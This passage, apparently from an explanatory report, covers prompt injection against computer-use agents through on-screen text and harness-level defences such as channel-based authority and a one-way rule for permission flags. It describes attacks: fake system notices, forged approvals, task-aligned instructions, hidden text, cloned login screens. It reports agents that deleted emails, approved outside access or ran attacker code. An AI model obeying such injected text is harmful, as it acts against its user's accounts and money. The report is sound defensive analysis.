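# Prompt injection through on-screen text in computer-use agents

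## What is a computer-use agent, and whose instructions count?

A computer-use agent is an AI model, together with the software around it, that operates programs roughly as a person does, by reading the screen and sending mouse clicks and keystrokes. People use these agents for tasks like filling in forms, comparing prices or testing a website. The *Operator System Card* describes OpenAI's Operator, an early research preview that interprets screenshots and uses the same buttons, menus and text fields that people see. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now all offer computer use to outside developers, who build it into their own products.

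An agent that reads the screen also reads whatever other people have put there. A web page can display text meant for the agent rather than the user, such as a fake system message or a claim that the user has already approved a payment. This is a form of prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants text in a model's input so that the model treats it as instructions.

*Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) distinguishes agents that call APIs (commands that one program publishes for others to use), agents that type into a command line, and agents that use the graphical interface. APIs are more reliable and efficient, but somebody has to build one for each service. The graphical interface works with any application that has a window. In 2025, agents often failed at using it because designers had made it for human eyes and hands, but they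 now fail much less often. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Tax for GUI Agents*, ran OpenAI's GPT 6 Astra on 55 desktop tasks under many different set-ups, and it averaged 88 points out of 100.

### One turn of the loop

The model only takes in text and images and produces text. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, captures the screen, carries out the actions the model requests and holds the permissions.

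Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for developers, gives an example in which a user asks Claude, Anthropic's model, to save a picture of a cat to the desktop. The harness sends Claude the user's message and a list of 17 actions that Claude may request, from a left click to zooming in on part of the screen. After receiving a screenshot of the desktop, Claude replies that it will open the web browser and requests a left click at a point 512 pixels across and 742 down, followed by a new screenshot. The harness performs the click and sends back the new screenshot. Claude can then request several actions at once, such as clicking near the top of the window, typing "pictures of cats" and taking another screenshot. The cycle repeats until Claude answers without requesting an action or the harness reaches a limit on the number of turns.

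The other two companies, Google and OpenAI, describe nearly the same cycle. Google has the harness attach a screenshot to the first request. Its models give positions on a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, and the harness converts them to real pixels. OpenAI describes the cycle as sending a task, executing the returned actions and returning a screenshot. It also warns developers that an action with the status "completed" has not yet been carried out on the computer, because the status means only that the model has finished writing the request.

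That gap between request and action gives the harness a good deal of influence. In one of Zhao and colleagues' test runs, a model had to insert an audio file into a presentation. It wrote each click coordinate as a one-item list, but the harness required a whole number. The harness rejected three attempts in a row, and the run ended before the model had clicked anything. With a different harness, the same model inserted the file, saved it and got full marks. Over all 55 tasks, one change in how the harness accepted actions cut the average score of the model Kimi K3 from 87.66 to 32.72 and raised that of Qwen3.8 Flash Next from 28.90 to 81.64. Zhao and colleagues measured task performance, not security, but if scores depend on the combination of model and harness, measured rates of successful attacks probably do too.

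Because the model can control the mouse only through the harness, the harness can refuse a requested action or hold it until a person approves it.

### The four parties

This loop involves four parties. The user states the task. The developer writes the harness and usually adds standing instructions, which the user may never see. The model chooses what to request next. The target app is the application or web page the user wants the agent to operate. OpenAI's *Computer Use*, a help page for its coding agent Codex, also uses the term "target app".

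Authority here means the standing to give the agent instructions or permission, and it depends on who is speaking and through which channel. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published an account of who has authority over their models, and neither includes the target app. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which Anthropic uses in training, names three "principals": Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and the end users. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* sets out a "chain of command" that gives every instruction an authority level and names OpenAI, developers and users as the sources of instructions.

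Treating the target app as a single party is a simplification, because strangers write much of what appears on many sites. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for confining browser agents, assumes an attacker who is one of these strangers. The attacker does not control GitHub or Amazon, but can write the title and description of a GitHub issue (a public bug report) or a product review on Amazon. A user who trusts the site has no particular reason to trust that text.

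### What the agent reads

Agents take in a target app in up to three forms, and many combine them.

The simplest representation of the screen an agent can receive is a screenshot, a grid of pixels. It works with every application and captures what a person would see, but it leaves out a lot. *Tactile* (2026), a design that combines several forms of screen representation, notes that a picture usually doesn't show what it calls "execution semantics", such as whether a control is enabled or whether the program offers a direct way to trigger it.

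In a browser, the harness can also extract the page's text. One sample program in OpenAI's guide returns this text and a short list of the page's controls, each with a role and a label, such as a text box labelled "Name".

An agent can also read the accessibility tree, a structured list of interface elements that the operating system makes available to screen readers and other aids for disabled users. *Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes each element as having a role, a name, a value, a state and a set of supported operations. An agent can therefore learn that an element is a checkbox, what its label is and whether it is ticked, without locating it in a screenshot. The tree may omit content that a program draws in its own way, and rows further down a long list may be missing until someone scrolls to them.

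The accessibility tree is often more reliable than the screenshot for finding a button, but it deserves little more trust where security is concerned. Although the tree arrives through the operating system, the application or its interface toolkit supplies the entries, and Wang and colleagues note that applications choose which properties to expose. Whoever draws a button can also decide what name the tree gives it. A comment that a stranger posts under an article can appear in the screenshot, the page text and the tree. The app's author and the people who post in the app therefore control much of what the agent learns through any of the three.

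All of this is observed content, meaning everything the agent reads while it works, including documents it opens and results its tools return. The harness determines how much of the earlier exchange to send with each new request, and the fullest setting that Zhao and colleagues tested keeps every previous turn. With that setting, text the agent read many steps ago can still be part of the input when the model chooses its next click. When the researchers replaced the full record with short notes on the model's own past actions and supplied only the current screenshot, average scores fell for all eight models, by between 7 and 24 points.

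### Indirect prompt injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. At first the attacker was usually the user, who typed something that made a chatbot ignore its developer's instructions. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term *indirect* prompt injection for attacks by someone who never interacts with the system directly. The attacker instead places instructions in material that the model is likely to retrieve, such as a web page or an email.

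When a program fetches a document and hands it to a language model, the document enters the same input as the user's request. The researchers argued that this "blurs the line between *data* and *instructions*", and they compared processing untrusted retrieved text to running arbitrary code. They demonstrated attacks on Bing's chat service, which ran on GPT-4, and on code-completion tools. They also found that text hidden from the user on a web page could steer the assistant in Microsoft's browser.

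Greshake and colleagues already considered models that call other programs and send email. A computer-use agent can encounter more injected text and do more in response, because it reads anything that appears in a window and can do most of what its user can do there, often in accounts where the user is already logged in. On-screen injection is indirect prompt injection through text or interface elements that the agent reads from the screen.

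Meng and colleagues describe a real attack on Operator that shows how little an attacker needs. The user made a routine request for the agent to investigate an issue on GitHub. The project was public, so anyone could post an issue, and this one contained text directing the agent to look up the user's private email address on another site, where the user was logged in, and pass it to a site the attacker controlled. The attack used only actions the agent could ordinarily perform for its user and did not depend on any flaw in GitHub or the browser.

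### Why a click is hard to judge

Such steps would be easier to catch if each request from the model specified its effect. Many agents do use named tools. For example, an email assistant may call a function for deleting a message, so the effect is clear before the harness carries out the call. A click has no such label. In Google's list of actions, it consists of two numbers between 0 and 999 and a short note of the model's intent. Meng and colleagues note that the same command may read an email or delete it, depending on the coordinates.

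Buttons that look the same can do different things. *HATS* (2026), a method for producing training data for these agents, gives the example of a "+" button that creates a folder in one context and adds a contact in another. The screen can also change before a click is sent. The model picks its coordinates from a screenshot, and a dialog may open over that spot before the harness clicks. The interface that Wang and colleagues built therefore compares the current arrangement of windows with the one in the last screenshot, and blocks the click if they differ. One of OpenAI's sample programs is stricter. It allows left clicks only inside the outline of one particular control, and looks up that outline again just before clicking. This works because the programmer knew in advance which control the task required, which is seldom true of open-ended tasks.

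This makes it hard to write rules for an agent. Meng and colleagues argue that a rule allowing clicks at only one point on the screen would be nonsensical, because the same point means different things on different sites and at different screen sizes. Rules about more meaningful actions can also be bypassed. In a preliminary experiment, they barred an agent from going directly to a certain website, and it reached the site by using a search engine and clicking on the result.

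The note of intent that Google's models attach helps a person reviewing the log. It is less useful as a safeguard because the model writes it after reading the screen, and a model misled by on-screen text may describe its click inaccurately.

### Whose instructions count

In mid-2026, an earlier edition of OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use* said, "Only direct instructions from the user count as permission." The present edition says that text in a page, a document or a tool result cannot grant permission or override the user's instructions. The reasons have to do with who controls the channel and need a separate argument.

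"Direct" instructions are only those the user types. In its detailed rules on consent, OpenAI tells developers to treat what the user types as valid intent, even when the request is risky. Text that the user pastes or quotes, and files that the user uploads, may come from anyone and never amount to permission by themselves. A user who pastes in an email and asks for a summary has not agreed to whatever the email requests. The model can't grant permission either. OpenAI writes that the model's request to act "is not user permission", so the developer's software has to check before it executes anything, and for some risky actions it has to ask the user at that moment.

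The agent still needs to use what it reads on the screen. If a booking form marks a field as required or shows that a date is sold out, the agent cannot do its job without taking that into account. Under the rule, the agent can use observed content to learn the state of the task, but that content cannot change what the agent is allowed to do.

Models do not follow the rule reliably. Anthropic warns developers that Claude sometimes follows commands it finds in web pages or images, even when they conflict with its instructions. Anthropic has trained Claude to resist these commands and by default also scans screenshots for likely injections, but it still advises developers to keep Claude away from sensitive data and actions.

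## What forms does injected on-screen text take?

Injected text usually misleads the model about who is speaking, what the user has permitted, or what the task requires. Published attacks use six main forms, and one message often combines several. The source of the text also matters, because avoiding malicious apps doesn't protect a user from what strangers post in legitimate ones.

### What the text pretends to be

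Some injected text looks like a message from the operating system or the agent's developer, which can mislead the model about who wrote it. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, tested attacks by a malicious app on agents that operate Android phones. In one test, the app displayed a false system notice about the phone's network, which caused an agent called AppAgent to delay its next screenshot.

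Text can also imitate the user. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* describes an email containing forged turns of conversation, designed to take control of Anthropic's browser agent when a user asked for a summary of recent emails. The imitation can be much cruder. In a scripted scenario in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), a study of how agents ask for approval, someone other than the agent's owner claims the owner's authority in a channel the agent reads.

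An attacker can also falsely claim that somebody has already approved the action. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (August 2025) describes an email posing as a request from the user's employer, which asked for messages to be deleted and said that no further confirmation was necessary. Claude deleted the user's emails without asking. The email misled Claude about who was speaking as well as about permission. Anthropic reports that its later defences stopped this attack.

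Orders to ignore earlier rules also concern permission, because a model that accepts them treats the user's or developer's limits as lifted. OpenAI lists such orders as a sign of prompt injection in its sample instructions for agents, which direct the agent to stop and ask the user. Zhang and colleagues used a narrower order against AppAgent. The user had asked it to send a message to a contact, but text in an altered screenshot directed it to type something else, and AppAgent typed the attacker's text.

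A fake security warning or pop-up presents an urgent problem that supposedly must be fixed before the task can continue. *MMA-SafetyBench* (2026), a set of safety tests for agents that handle images as well as text, includes a test in which a user asks an agent to clean up a slow phone. When a false warning about damage to the phone appeared, the agent dropped the cleanup and chose a point inside the warning's button. The test recorded only that choice, not whether a real phone would have restarted.

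Injected text can also describe a harmful action as an ordinary step in the task. In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) asked browser agents to read a page about a billing export and summarize the next steps. A note on the page presented an access review as a required first step. The agents followed the link and approved a third party's access to the user's account. One then reported the approval to the user as progress.

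In Hossen's other scenario, the user asked the agent to complete any pending setup tasks, and the page supplied an outside web address that would receive the account's billing events. The user had not chosen where that data should go. Agents built on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 completed the unauthorized action in all 73 runs without a defence. When the page showed a harmless note instead, no agent sent the request in any of 92 runs. The test service accepted the agent's click without asking the user to log in again or confirm elsewhere. A real service that required either step might have stopped some of these attacks.

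Hossen's note did not order the agent to disregard its task, so a filter that looks for such orders would miss it. *Mind the Web* (2025) calls this approach "task-aligned injection" and describes its use in comments, reviews and advertisements. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) also bars its test attacks from using invented user consent, claims of a manager's approval or false identities, so the attacks have to rely on the argument that an action serves the user or suits the situation. Such a message may contain no lie about authority for the agent to detect, but the agent still has no permission to act on it.

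Some evidence suggests that injected text is more effective when it fits the user's task. In *MobileProbe*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested three phone agents using software that revised the attacks after each failure. Attacks meant to steal information or make unauthorized changes while leaving the user's task alone succeeded in 85.2 to 91.7% of cases, depending on the agent and the aim. Attacks meant to stop the task succeeded in 75.0 to 81.0%. The researchers suggest that agents resist text more when it openly contradicts the user's request.

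### Who controls the pixels

*A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents*, a 2025 Microsoft study by Jones, Severi and colleagues, assumes an attacker who cannot alter the agent's software or model but can influence web pages, linked files, interface elements and the results of outside tools. In practice, different people control these, and they need different kinds of access.

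The app's author has the most control, because they decide what every button looks like and what it does. Jones and colleagues built a page with a button that appeared to open a blog but submitted a simulated payment on another site. The user had asked OpenAI's Operator to enter the blog and summarize the latest post, and Operator clicked the only visible button. The page didn't need to give Operator any instructions, because the button matched the user's request.

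On a phone, the injected text may come from someone who has altered a popular app and distributed the copy. Jin and colleagues tested this case with fake dialogs that imitate requests from the app or the system. Users can reduce this risk by getting apps from official stores, but that doesn't protect against text other people write in genuine apps.

Someone who sends an email or shares a PDF controls the whole document and can choose who receives it. The user may recognize the sender's name, but the name can be false, as it was in the email that told Claude to delete messages. Avoiding such documents is often impractical because the agent's task is to read them. In an example from Anthropic, a user asks Claude to read recent emails and draft replies to meeting requests, and one of the emails is disguised as a supplier's enquiry but contains hidden instructions.

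### Strangers posting in an honest app

People who trust a shopping app trust the company behind it to charge them correctly and deliver what they order. But the app also displays customer reviews, which the company did not write, in the company's own typeface and beside its own buttons. A properly working app reproduces a malicious review exactly as the reviewer wrote it, so an agent cannot infer from the app's trustworthiness that a reviewer is honest.

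Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, names malicious sites, third-party content embedded in a page, and user reviews as sources of injection. OpenAI advises developers to keep a list of approved sites and block everything else, but this is only a partial defense because approving a site also lets in comments from anyone who can post there.

*MIRAGE* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation on phones. The attacker can write only ordinary user content, such as a review, comment or message, and cannot change the agent, the app or the operating system. The researchers collected 96 screenshots from ten popular apps, including Amazon, WhatsApp and TikTok. Their software then found the places where users can write, composed text for each and edited it into the image. A final stage removed flawed images and balanced the collection across apps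 and attackers' aims. The final set has 1,111 altered screenshots covering eleven aims, such as making the agent follow an account or grant a permission.

Each test gave a model one altered screenshot and one harmless goal, and the model had to choose a single action, such as a tap or a swipe. An attack succeeded if the model chose the attacker's action. Attack success rates for the five models ranged from 23.0% for Qwen3-VL-32B to 30.2% for GPT-4o mini.

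The choice of app made more difference than the choice of model. Averaged across the models, attacks succeeded in 43% of the Amazon tests and 20% of the TikTok tests. Guo and colleagues attribute this gap to how much of the screen is taken up by user content. The attacker's aim mattered even more. Text that looked like routine guidance, such as an instruction to wait or continue, succeeded in up to 88% of tests, while attempts to redirect the model to a different action in the same app succeeded in 17 to 26%.

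The highest figures are probably too high, because a model may wait or scroll even without the injected text, and the researchers did not run the models on the same screenshots without it. They acknowledge this limitation, and also that a one-step test cannot show whether an agent would later correct its mistake. The models tested are also much weaker than those in current commercial agents, and the study left out models built specifically for operating phones. *MIRAGE* is better evidence that ordinary posts can redirect an agent than of how often they would redirect a good current one.

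The study's results also cast doubt on detecting injected text by its appearance. Human raters gave the *MIRAGE* images 3.02 out of 5 for realism, compared with 2.52 for an earlier attack, although the raters agreed only weakly. Among the *MIRAGE* images, a language model's realism scores had almost no correlation with attack success (−0.03). A model used to detect altered screenshots flagged 58.7% of them, but also 36.5% of the untouched ones. A real attacker who posts through the app would leave no editing marks for such a filter to find.

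When Jin and colleagues allowed up to 15 attempts per task to improve each attack, posted text succeeded in 78.0 to 81.8% of cases and fake dialogs in 88.9 to 95.7%. This does not establish that dialogs are more dangerous, because the researchers counted a dialog as successful as soon as the agent pressed its accept button, whereas posted text generally had to bring about the harmful result. When they used ready-made templates from older tests instead, posted text succeeded more often than dialogs against all three agents.

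### Another app on the same phone

Android lets an app draw over other apps if the user has given it permission. An agent may therefore see an attacker's text even when it has opened the right app and that app contains no malicious posts. Jin and colleagues excluded this possibility because Android does not grant the permission by default, but Zhang and colleagues included it because many people grant such permissions to utility apps.

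Zhang and colleagues tested five open-source agent frameworks: AppAgent, AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent-v3, Open-AutoGLM and MobA. Each runs on a PC that takes screenshots of a connected phone and sends it commands. The attacker is an app that the user has installed and that has no administrator access to the phone. The researchers built seven attacks, three through the screen and four through the connections between phone and PC, and ran 20 trials of each. Every framework was vulnerable to at least six of the attacks.

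Two of the screen attacks used text that people cannot see but a screenshot records. In one, the text was too faint for a person to notice. In the other, it was in parts of the image that the physical display does not show. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, read the faint text in at least 18 of 20 trials, and all five frameworks picked up the text that the display left out. Both tests measured only whether the text was read, not whether an agent would obey it. The faint text was a harmless sentence, and in the other test the researchers counted a success when the agent recognized the words. Still, a user who watches the phone while the agent works may not see everything the agent sees.

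Hidden text can also reach agents by other routes. Anthropic tested its browser agent against attacks that used web addresses, browser tab titles and form fields invisible to people. *Not an A11y* (2026) studies text that attackers can insert into Android's accessibility tree, where an agent may read it even though the agent's own software is not malicious.

In the remaining screen attack, the malicious app waited for WeChat to open and covered it with a copy of WeChat's login screen. The researchers had asked the agents to log in to WeChat, and all five entered the login details into the copy in all 20 trials. The copy contained no instructions, and the agents were wrong only about which app had drawn it, as people sometimes are. An attacker could use the same method to show the user a fake approval request.

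An attacker can sometimes alter the screenshot instead of drawing on the screen. Four of the frameworks saved each screenshot on the phone before the PC collected it, and the malicious app could alter the file in between. This worked in at least 19 of 20 trials on each of the four. MobA avoided the problem by sending the image straight to the PC. In a demonstration against AppAgent, the researchers combined the false network notice, an altered screenshot and a flaw in how AppAgent handled text to run a command on the user's PC from an app on the phone.

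Zhang and colleagues present these as tests of whether the attacks are possible, and 20 laboratory trials cannot show how common they are. The user has to install a malicious app first, which is less likely with a carefully checked app store. The study did not cover phone makers' built-in assistants, which have different permissions.

### Injection among other weaknesses

Jones and colleagues' 2025 classification places on-screen injection in a wider set of problems. They divide the vulnerabilities of computer-use agents into seven classes:

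- deceptive interfaces, including screens that change between the screenshot and the click
- running an attacker's code through a series of ordinary actions
- exposure of the model's private reasoning
- ways around human confirmation
- indirect prompt injection
- unclear identity and excessive delegation, where a service cannot tell whether the user or the agent acted
- harmful content, such as misinformation or private details that the agent has pieced together

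These classes overlap because some, such as indirect prompt injection, describe how an attacker gets in, while others, such as running an attacker's code, describe what that can lead to. One of the researchers' attacks on Operator involved both. It began with a forum post disguised as a helpful technical tip. Operator followed the tip through several steps that each looked fairly ordinary, and the attacker's code then ran inside Operator's isolated environment. The attack also got past the human confirmation that should have interrupted it.

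OpenAI has since added protections against the attacks in the study. But Jones and colleagues found the same classes of weakness in several other agents with different models and tools, and concluded that a shared design was the cause. By their account, the agents kept no reliable record of where each piece of text came from, so a stranger's forum post could influence an action in much the same way as the user's request.

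## Why can an app not raise its own status by what it displays?

A sentence approving a payment gives permission if the user typed it to the agent, but not if a web page displayed it. Jones and colleagues found that an agent cannot tell these two cases apart if it keeps no reliable record of where its text came from. The page's author controls everything in the window, so they can copy the wording and layout of a real approval, but they do not control whether the user approved anything.

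### The argument from channels

Computer security has long settled such questions by how a message arrived. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) sets out a theory of "principals", which include named people, programs and communication channels such as network connections. One principal can "speak for" another. If a connection speaks for Alice, the system may treat a request that arrives on it as Alice's own.

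A computer-use agent has one channel for the user, who types requests and answers into the harness's own window. It has another for observed content. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Permission has to come from someone with the authority to give it, through a channel that speaks for that person.
2. The target app controls only what appears in the observation channel.
3. The app can display the same words there whether or not the user has approved anything.
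4. A displayed "approved" is therefore evidence that the app displayed it, and gives the harness no grounds for recording an approval by the user.

An app's message that the user approved an action is decent evidence only if the agent already knows that the app and everyone able to post in it are honest, which the message can't establish. The message is also unnecessary, because users approve actions through the harness, which keeps its own record. An on-screen claim of approval either repeats that record or is unsupported.

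OpenAI builds the same idea into the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. The October 2025 edition gives every message a role, such as developer, user or tool (OpenAI, 2025). The application sets the role, and the model cannot generate it. Tool results, quoted text and images have no authority by default, so words in a screenshot have none either, however official they look. The Spec also covers text that argues for authority instead of claiming it. Commands, moral appeals and logical arguments in content with less authority should not change how the model interprets rules with more authority.

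All this depends on the harness labelling its inputs correctly. The Spec says the user role covers input from end users, but is also "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". Unquoted text in a user message has the user's authority, so a developer who copies a web page straight into such a message accidentally gives the page that authority. OpenAI advises developers to put untrusted text in specially marked blocks or in a structured format such as JSON, because otherwise it may be extremely difficult for the model to tell injected instructions from real ones.

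### Three meanings of "cannot"

"An app cannot give itself permission" may be a norm, meaning that the app has no right to do so, or a description of the design, meaning that the harness gives the app no way to do so. People may also read it as an empirical claim that a model will never be fooled into acting as if the app had permission.

The argument from channels proves the norm if one accepts that authority starts with the user, the developer and the model's maker. A company could decide that its own internal apps may give agents orders, but the apps would then get their authority from the company, as developer, rather than from what they display.

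The norm leads to the design property only if the harness decides permissions without relying on observed content. If it does, an app cannot raise its own status by what it displays, because the app controls only content that does not affect the decision. Whether a particular harness works this way depends on its code. An engineer can accept this whole argument about what to build and still ship a harness that relies on the model's report of what the user approved.

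The empirical claim is false, as Hossen's attacks and others have shown. According to *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), OpenAI's automated attack-testing system consistently got past GPT-5.5's defenses. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the Spec is "not a claim that our models already behave this way perfectly today". The Spec describes behavior that OpenAI usually hopes to reach within about three months, and it covers the model, not the whole product. Because models still make these mistakes, it makes sense to want the design property as well as the norm.

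*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) proposes an architecture to stop agents from leaking private information, which separates a "cooperative" layer from a "mandatory" one. The cooperative layer consists of prompts and programming interfaces, and relies on the agent behaving as asked. The mandatory layer runs in code the agent cannot influence, so its protection holds however the agent interprets the task.

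### The one-way rule for policy flags

A policy flag is a setting in the harness that determines whether an action is allowed, needs confirmation or is blocked. Every requested action must pass the action gate, a check in the harness that reads these flags before the action runs. The design property is that no change in observed content may make a policy flag more permissive if the user's inputs and the developer's settings stay fixed.

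To make this exact, rank the three settings from least to most permissive: blocked, needs confirmation, allowed. Let F₀(a) be the flag for action *a* at the start of the task, when it depends only on the user and the developer. Let Fₜ(a) be the same flag after the agent has read *t* screens. The rule is that, for every action and whatever the next screen contains,

Fₜ₊₁(a) ≤ Fₜ(a)

unless the user or developer has given a new instruction in the meantime. It follows that Fₜ(a) ≤ F₀(a), so no sequence of screens can leave the agent with more permission than it started with. The model's beliefs do not appear anywhere in the formula.

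The rule compares one moment with the next because observed content may make the agent more cautious, as OpenAI recommends when something looks like an injection. Suppose the harness responds to a suspicious page by moving payments from "allowed" to "needs confirmation". When the page disappears, the setting must stay at "needs confirmation", and only the user or developer can change it back. Otherwise an attacker could display something alarming, remove it, and get the harness to restore a permission because of what the screen now shows.

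Anyone who can display alarming text can still disrupt a cautious agent by making it stop. The rule limits unauthorized actions but causes some tasks to be interrupted. That is a good trade for most users, since an unnecessary question is easier to put right than an unauthorized payment, though stopping could do real harm if the task is urgent.

### The confused deputy

The danger of mixing up two sources of authority is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates programmers' code into a form the computer can run. The compiler recorded statistics about its use in a file in its own directory, so the company gave it permission to write there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output.

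Tymshare kept its billing records in the same directory. A user who had learned the billing file's name gave that name to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler's licence covered the directory, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

Hardy points out that the code for writing debugging output was correct when it was written. It became wrong when the company added the licence, because the compiler then had authority from two sources, the person running it and the licence, and "no way to keep them apart". The licence was meant for statistics and the user's authority for debugging output, but the compiler could not specify this to the operating system. Checking file names would not have solved the problem, because the directory held other sensitive files and some people had good reason to write there. Hardy preferred *capabilities*,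 each of which identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. A user with no right to change the billing file would have had no capability for that file to pass to the compiler.

A browser agent is in much the same position as the compiler. Its licence is the user's logged-in account, and text on a page can misdirect it as the file name misdirected the compiler. When the agent clicks, the website receives a request from a logged-in customer, much as the operating system received one from a licensed compiler. The agent's position is arguably worse, because the compiler's user was at least entitled to name an output file, while a stranger who writes a product review is not entitled to direct the agent at all.

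*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), suggests viewing prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy". SQL injection is an older attack in which a database runs an attacker's text as a command, and programmers can prevent it by sending commands and data separately. Language models do not separate the two internally. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the view that prompt injection may therefore never be "totally mitigated" in the same way, and The Record reports that the traditional ways of fixing a confused deputy do not apply to language models.

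That pessimism is reasonable for the model but not for the harness, which is ordinary software. The harness receives the user's answers and the app's screenshots as separate inputs, and it can keep them separate when it sets a flag. So on-screen text may still confuse the model without changing the permissions, which the harness holds.

### Biba's integrity rule

In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), Rajani, Garg and Rezk gave what they describe as the first formal definition of freedom from confused-deputy attacks in a programming-language setting. They related it to information-flow integrity, the study of how untrustworthy data can affect trustworthy data. A founding document of that field is MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), which K. J. Biba wrote for a US Air Force project. Military computer security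 had until then dealt mainly with leaks of secrets, but Biba asked how to stop people from corrupting information.

Each program and file has an integrity level. Under Biba's *strict integrity* policy, a program may read only from its own level or above, and may modify only what is at that level or below. Biba proves that if information can travel from one file to another through any chain of programs, the destination never has a higher level than the source. Less trusted data therefore cannot alter more trusted data, even indirectly.

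Applied literally, this would stop a trusted agent from looking at a web page. Biba also described a *low-water mark* policy, which lets a program read anything but lowers its level to that of the least trusted thing it has read. The level never goes back up. Biba acknowledged that this has "rather disagreeable behavior", because a program can lock itself out of files it needs and recover only by starting again. A third policy, *ring*, keeps levels fixed. A program may read anything but still may not modify anything above its own level, and is responsible for checking what it reads.

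The one-way rule most resembles the ring policy, with the model at a low level and the policy flags above it. The model may read any page but may not loosen a flag. The rule also has to cover chains, which concerned Biba too. A model might read a false claim of approval on the screen, write it into its notes and later present the notes to the harness, when the screen is no longer involved. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* uses a related precaution for private data, in which a summary inherits the restrictions on every record it draws on, so that paraphrasing cannot erase where the information came from.

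The one-way rule deliberately lets the screen tighten a flag, which causes the nuisance described above. Biba's rule is stricter on this point and would forbid a low-level source from changing a high-level flag in either direction.

Several recent designs apply Biba's idea to the agent's actions as well as its permissions. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep information between requests, adopts the principle that low-integrity data should not influence actions requiring higher-integrity inputs. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) presents FIDES, a system that marks an email from outside as low integrity. While the email is in the planning model's context, FIDES blocks the model from taking consequential actions, such as sending a message to an external address. The decision is a fixed calculation on the labels, so it doesn't depend on anyone spotting the attack.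 According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), an agent using FIDES can choose to inspect untrusted content, but doing so restricts what it may do afterwards.

This policy is very close to the low-water mark and has the same drawback. An agent that works from screenshots reads untrusted content at almost every step, so it would soon need the user's help with nearly everything important. The one-way rule requires the user's help less often because it protects only the flags. Injected text can still lead the agent to take an action that the flags allow.

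A stronger formal property, *noninterference*, requires that changing the untrusted inputs have no effect on the trusted results. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) states a version for programs that call language models. Since a model can answer the same question differently each time, this version compares the probabilities of different results. Noninterference would be too strict for policy flags that are meant to tighten when something looks wrong.

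### A false approval on an invoice page

Suppose a user asks an agent to download last month's invoice from a supplier's website, where the user is logged in and has a saved card. The page shows a box with a claim that the user has already approved payment of the balance and a button to complete the payment. Suppose the model treats the claim as true and requests a click on the button.

A harness might keep a list of what the user has approved and let the model update it. If the model adds a payment the user never approved, the flag for payments changes from "needs confirmation" to "allowed", the action gate lets the click through, and the supplier charges the card. The log then contains a false approval, which could make the charge harder for the user to dispute.

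A harness that follows the one-way rule records an approval only when the user gives one in the harness's own window. The model has the same false belief and requests the same click. The harness has recorded a request to download an invoice but no approval for a payment, so the flag still reads "needs confirmation". The harness pauses before the click and asks the user, who declines.

| | Screen text can loosen the flag | One-way rule |
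|---|---|---|
| What the model believes | The user approved the payment | The user approved the payment |
| What the harness records | Payment approved | Download requested, no payment approved |
| What the harness executes | The click that pays | No payment; the download can continue |

The model treats the box as true in both columns, so the rule has not made the model any harder to fool. If the model had recognized the box as false, neither harness would have paid anything. The rule is also slightly inconvenient when the claim is true, because the harness still prompts the user to confirm a payment they approved that morning in the supplier's phone app.

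The harness must also recognize that the click would make a payment. A harness that relied on the label on Jones and colleagues' disguised payment button would have classified the click as ordinary browsing and never checked the payment flag. The flag would not have changed, but the app's label would in effect have determined which flag applied. The rule must therefore also prevent a label supplied by the app from moving a click into a more permissive class. This is hard to do when the harness receives only the click's screen coordinates, and it is one of the main problems in designing an action gate.

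### Some on-screen messages are genuine

A bank's confirmation page may be accurate, and a system dialog may really come from the operating system. It seems wasteful for an agent to ignore a true statement that the user has approved something.

The agent can still treat the bank's page as true, report its contents to the user and use them to decide what to do next. But if the harness accepted genuine on-screen messages as permission, it would also have to accept copies as good as Zhang and colleagues' imitation of WeChat's login screen, because both reach it as pixels. The operating system can send the harness information about permissions through a separate channel that apps cannot write to.

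A message the user really did write is a harder case. An agent sorting the user's inbox may find a note from the user telling a colleague to pay a bill. The note is good evidence of what the user wants, but the user gave the instruction to the colleague, and the harness cannot verify who wrote it from a name on the screen. The agent can mention the note when it asks the user for confirmation.

The user's own channel can also carry other people's words. In one of the OpenAI examples, a user pastes an article about productivity and asks for a summary to send to colleagues. The pasted text ends with an instruction to search the user's email for sensitive numbers and forward them. The recommended response is to draft the summary, point out the extra instruction, and not act on it unless the user asks again. The channel does not fully identify who wrote the instruction, because the harness may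 be unable to tell which sentences the user typed and which they pasted.

### Users do delegate

People often tell an agent to follow the instructions on a page, such as a recipe or a setup guide, which seems to give the text on the screen authority.

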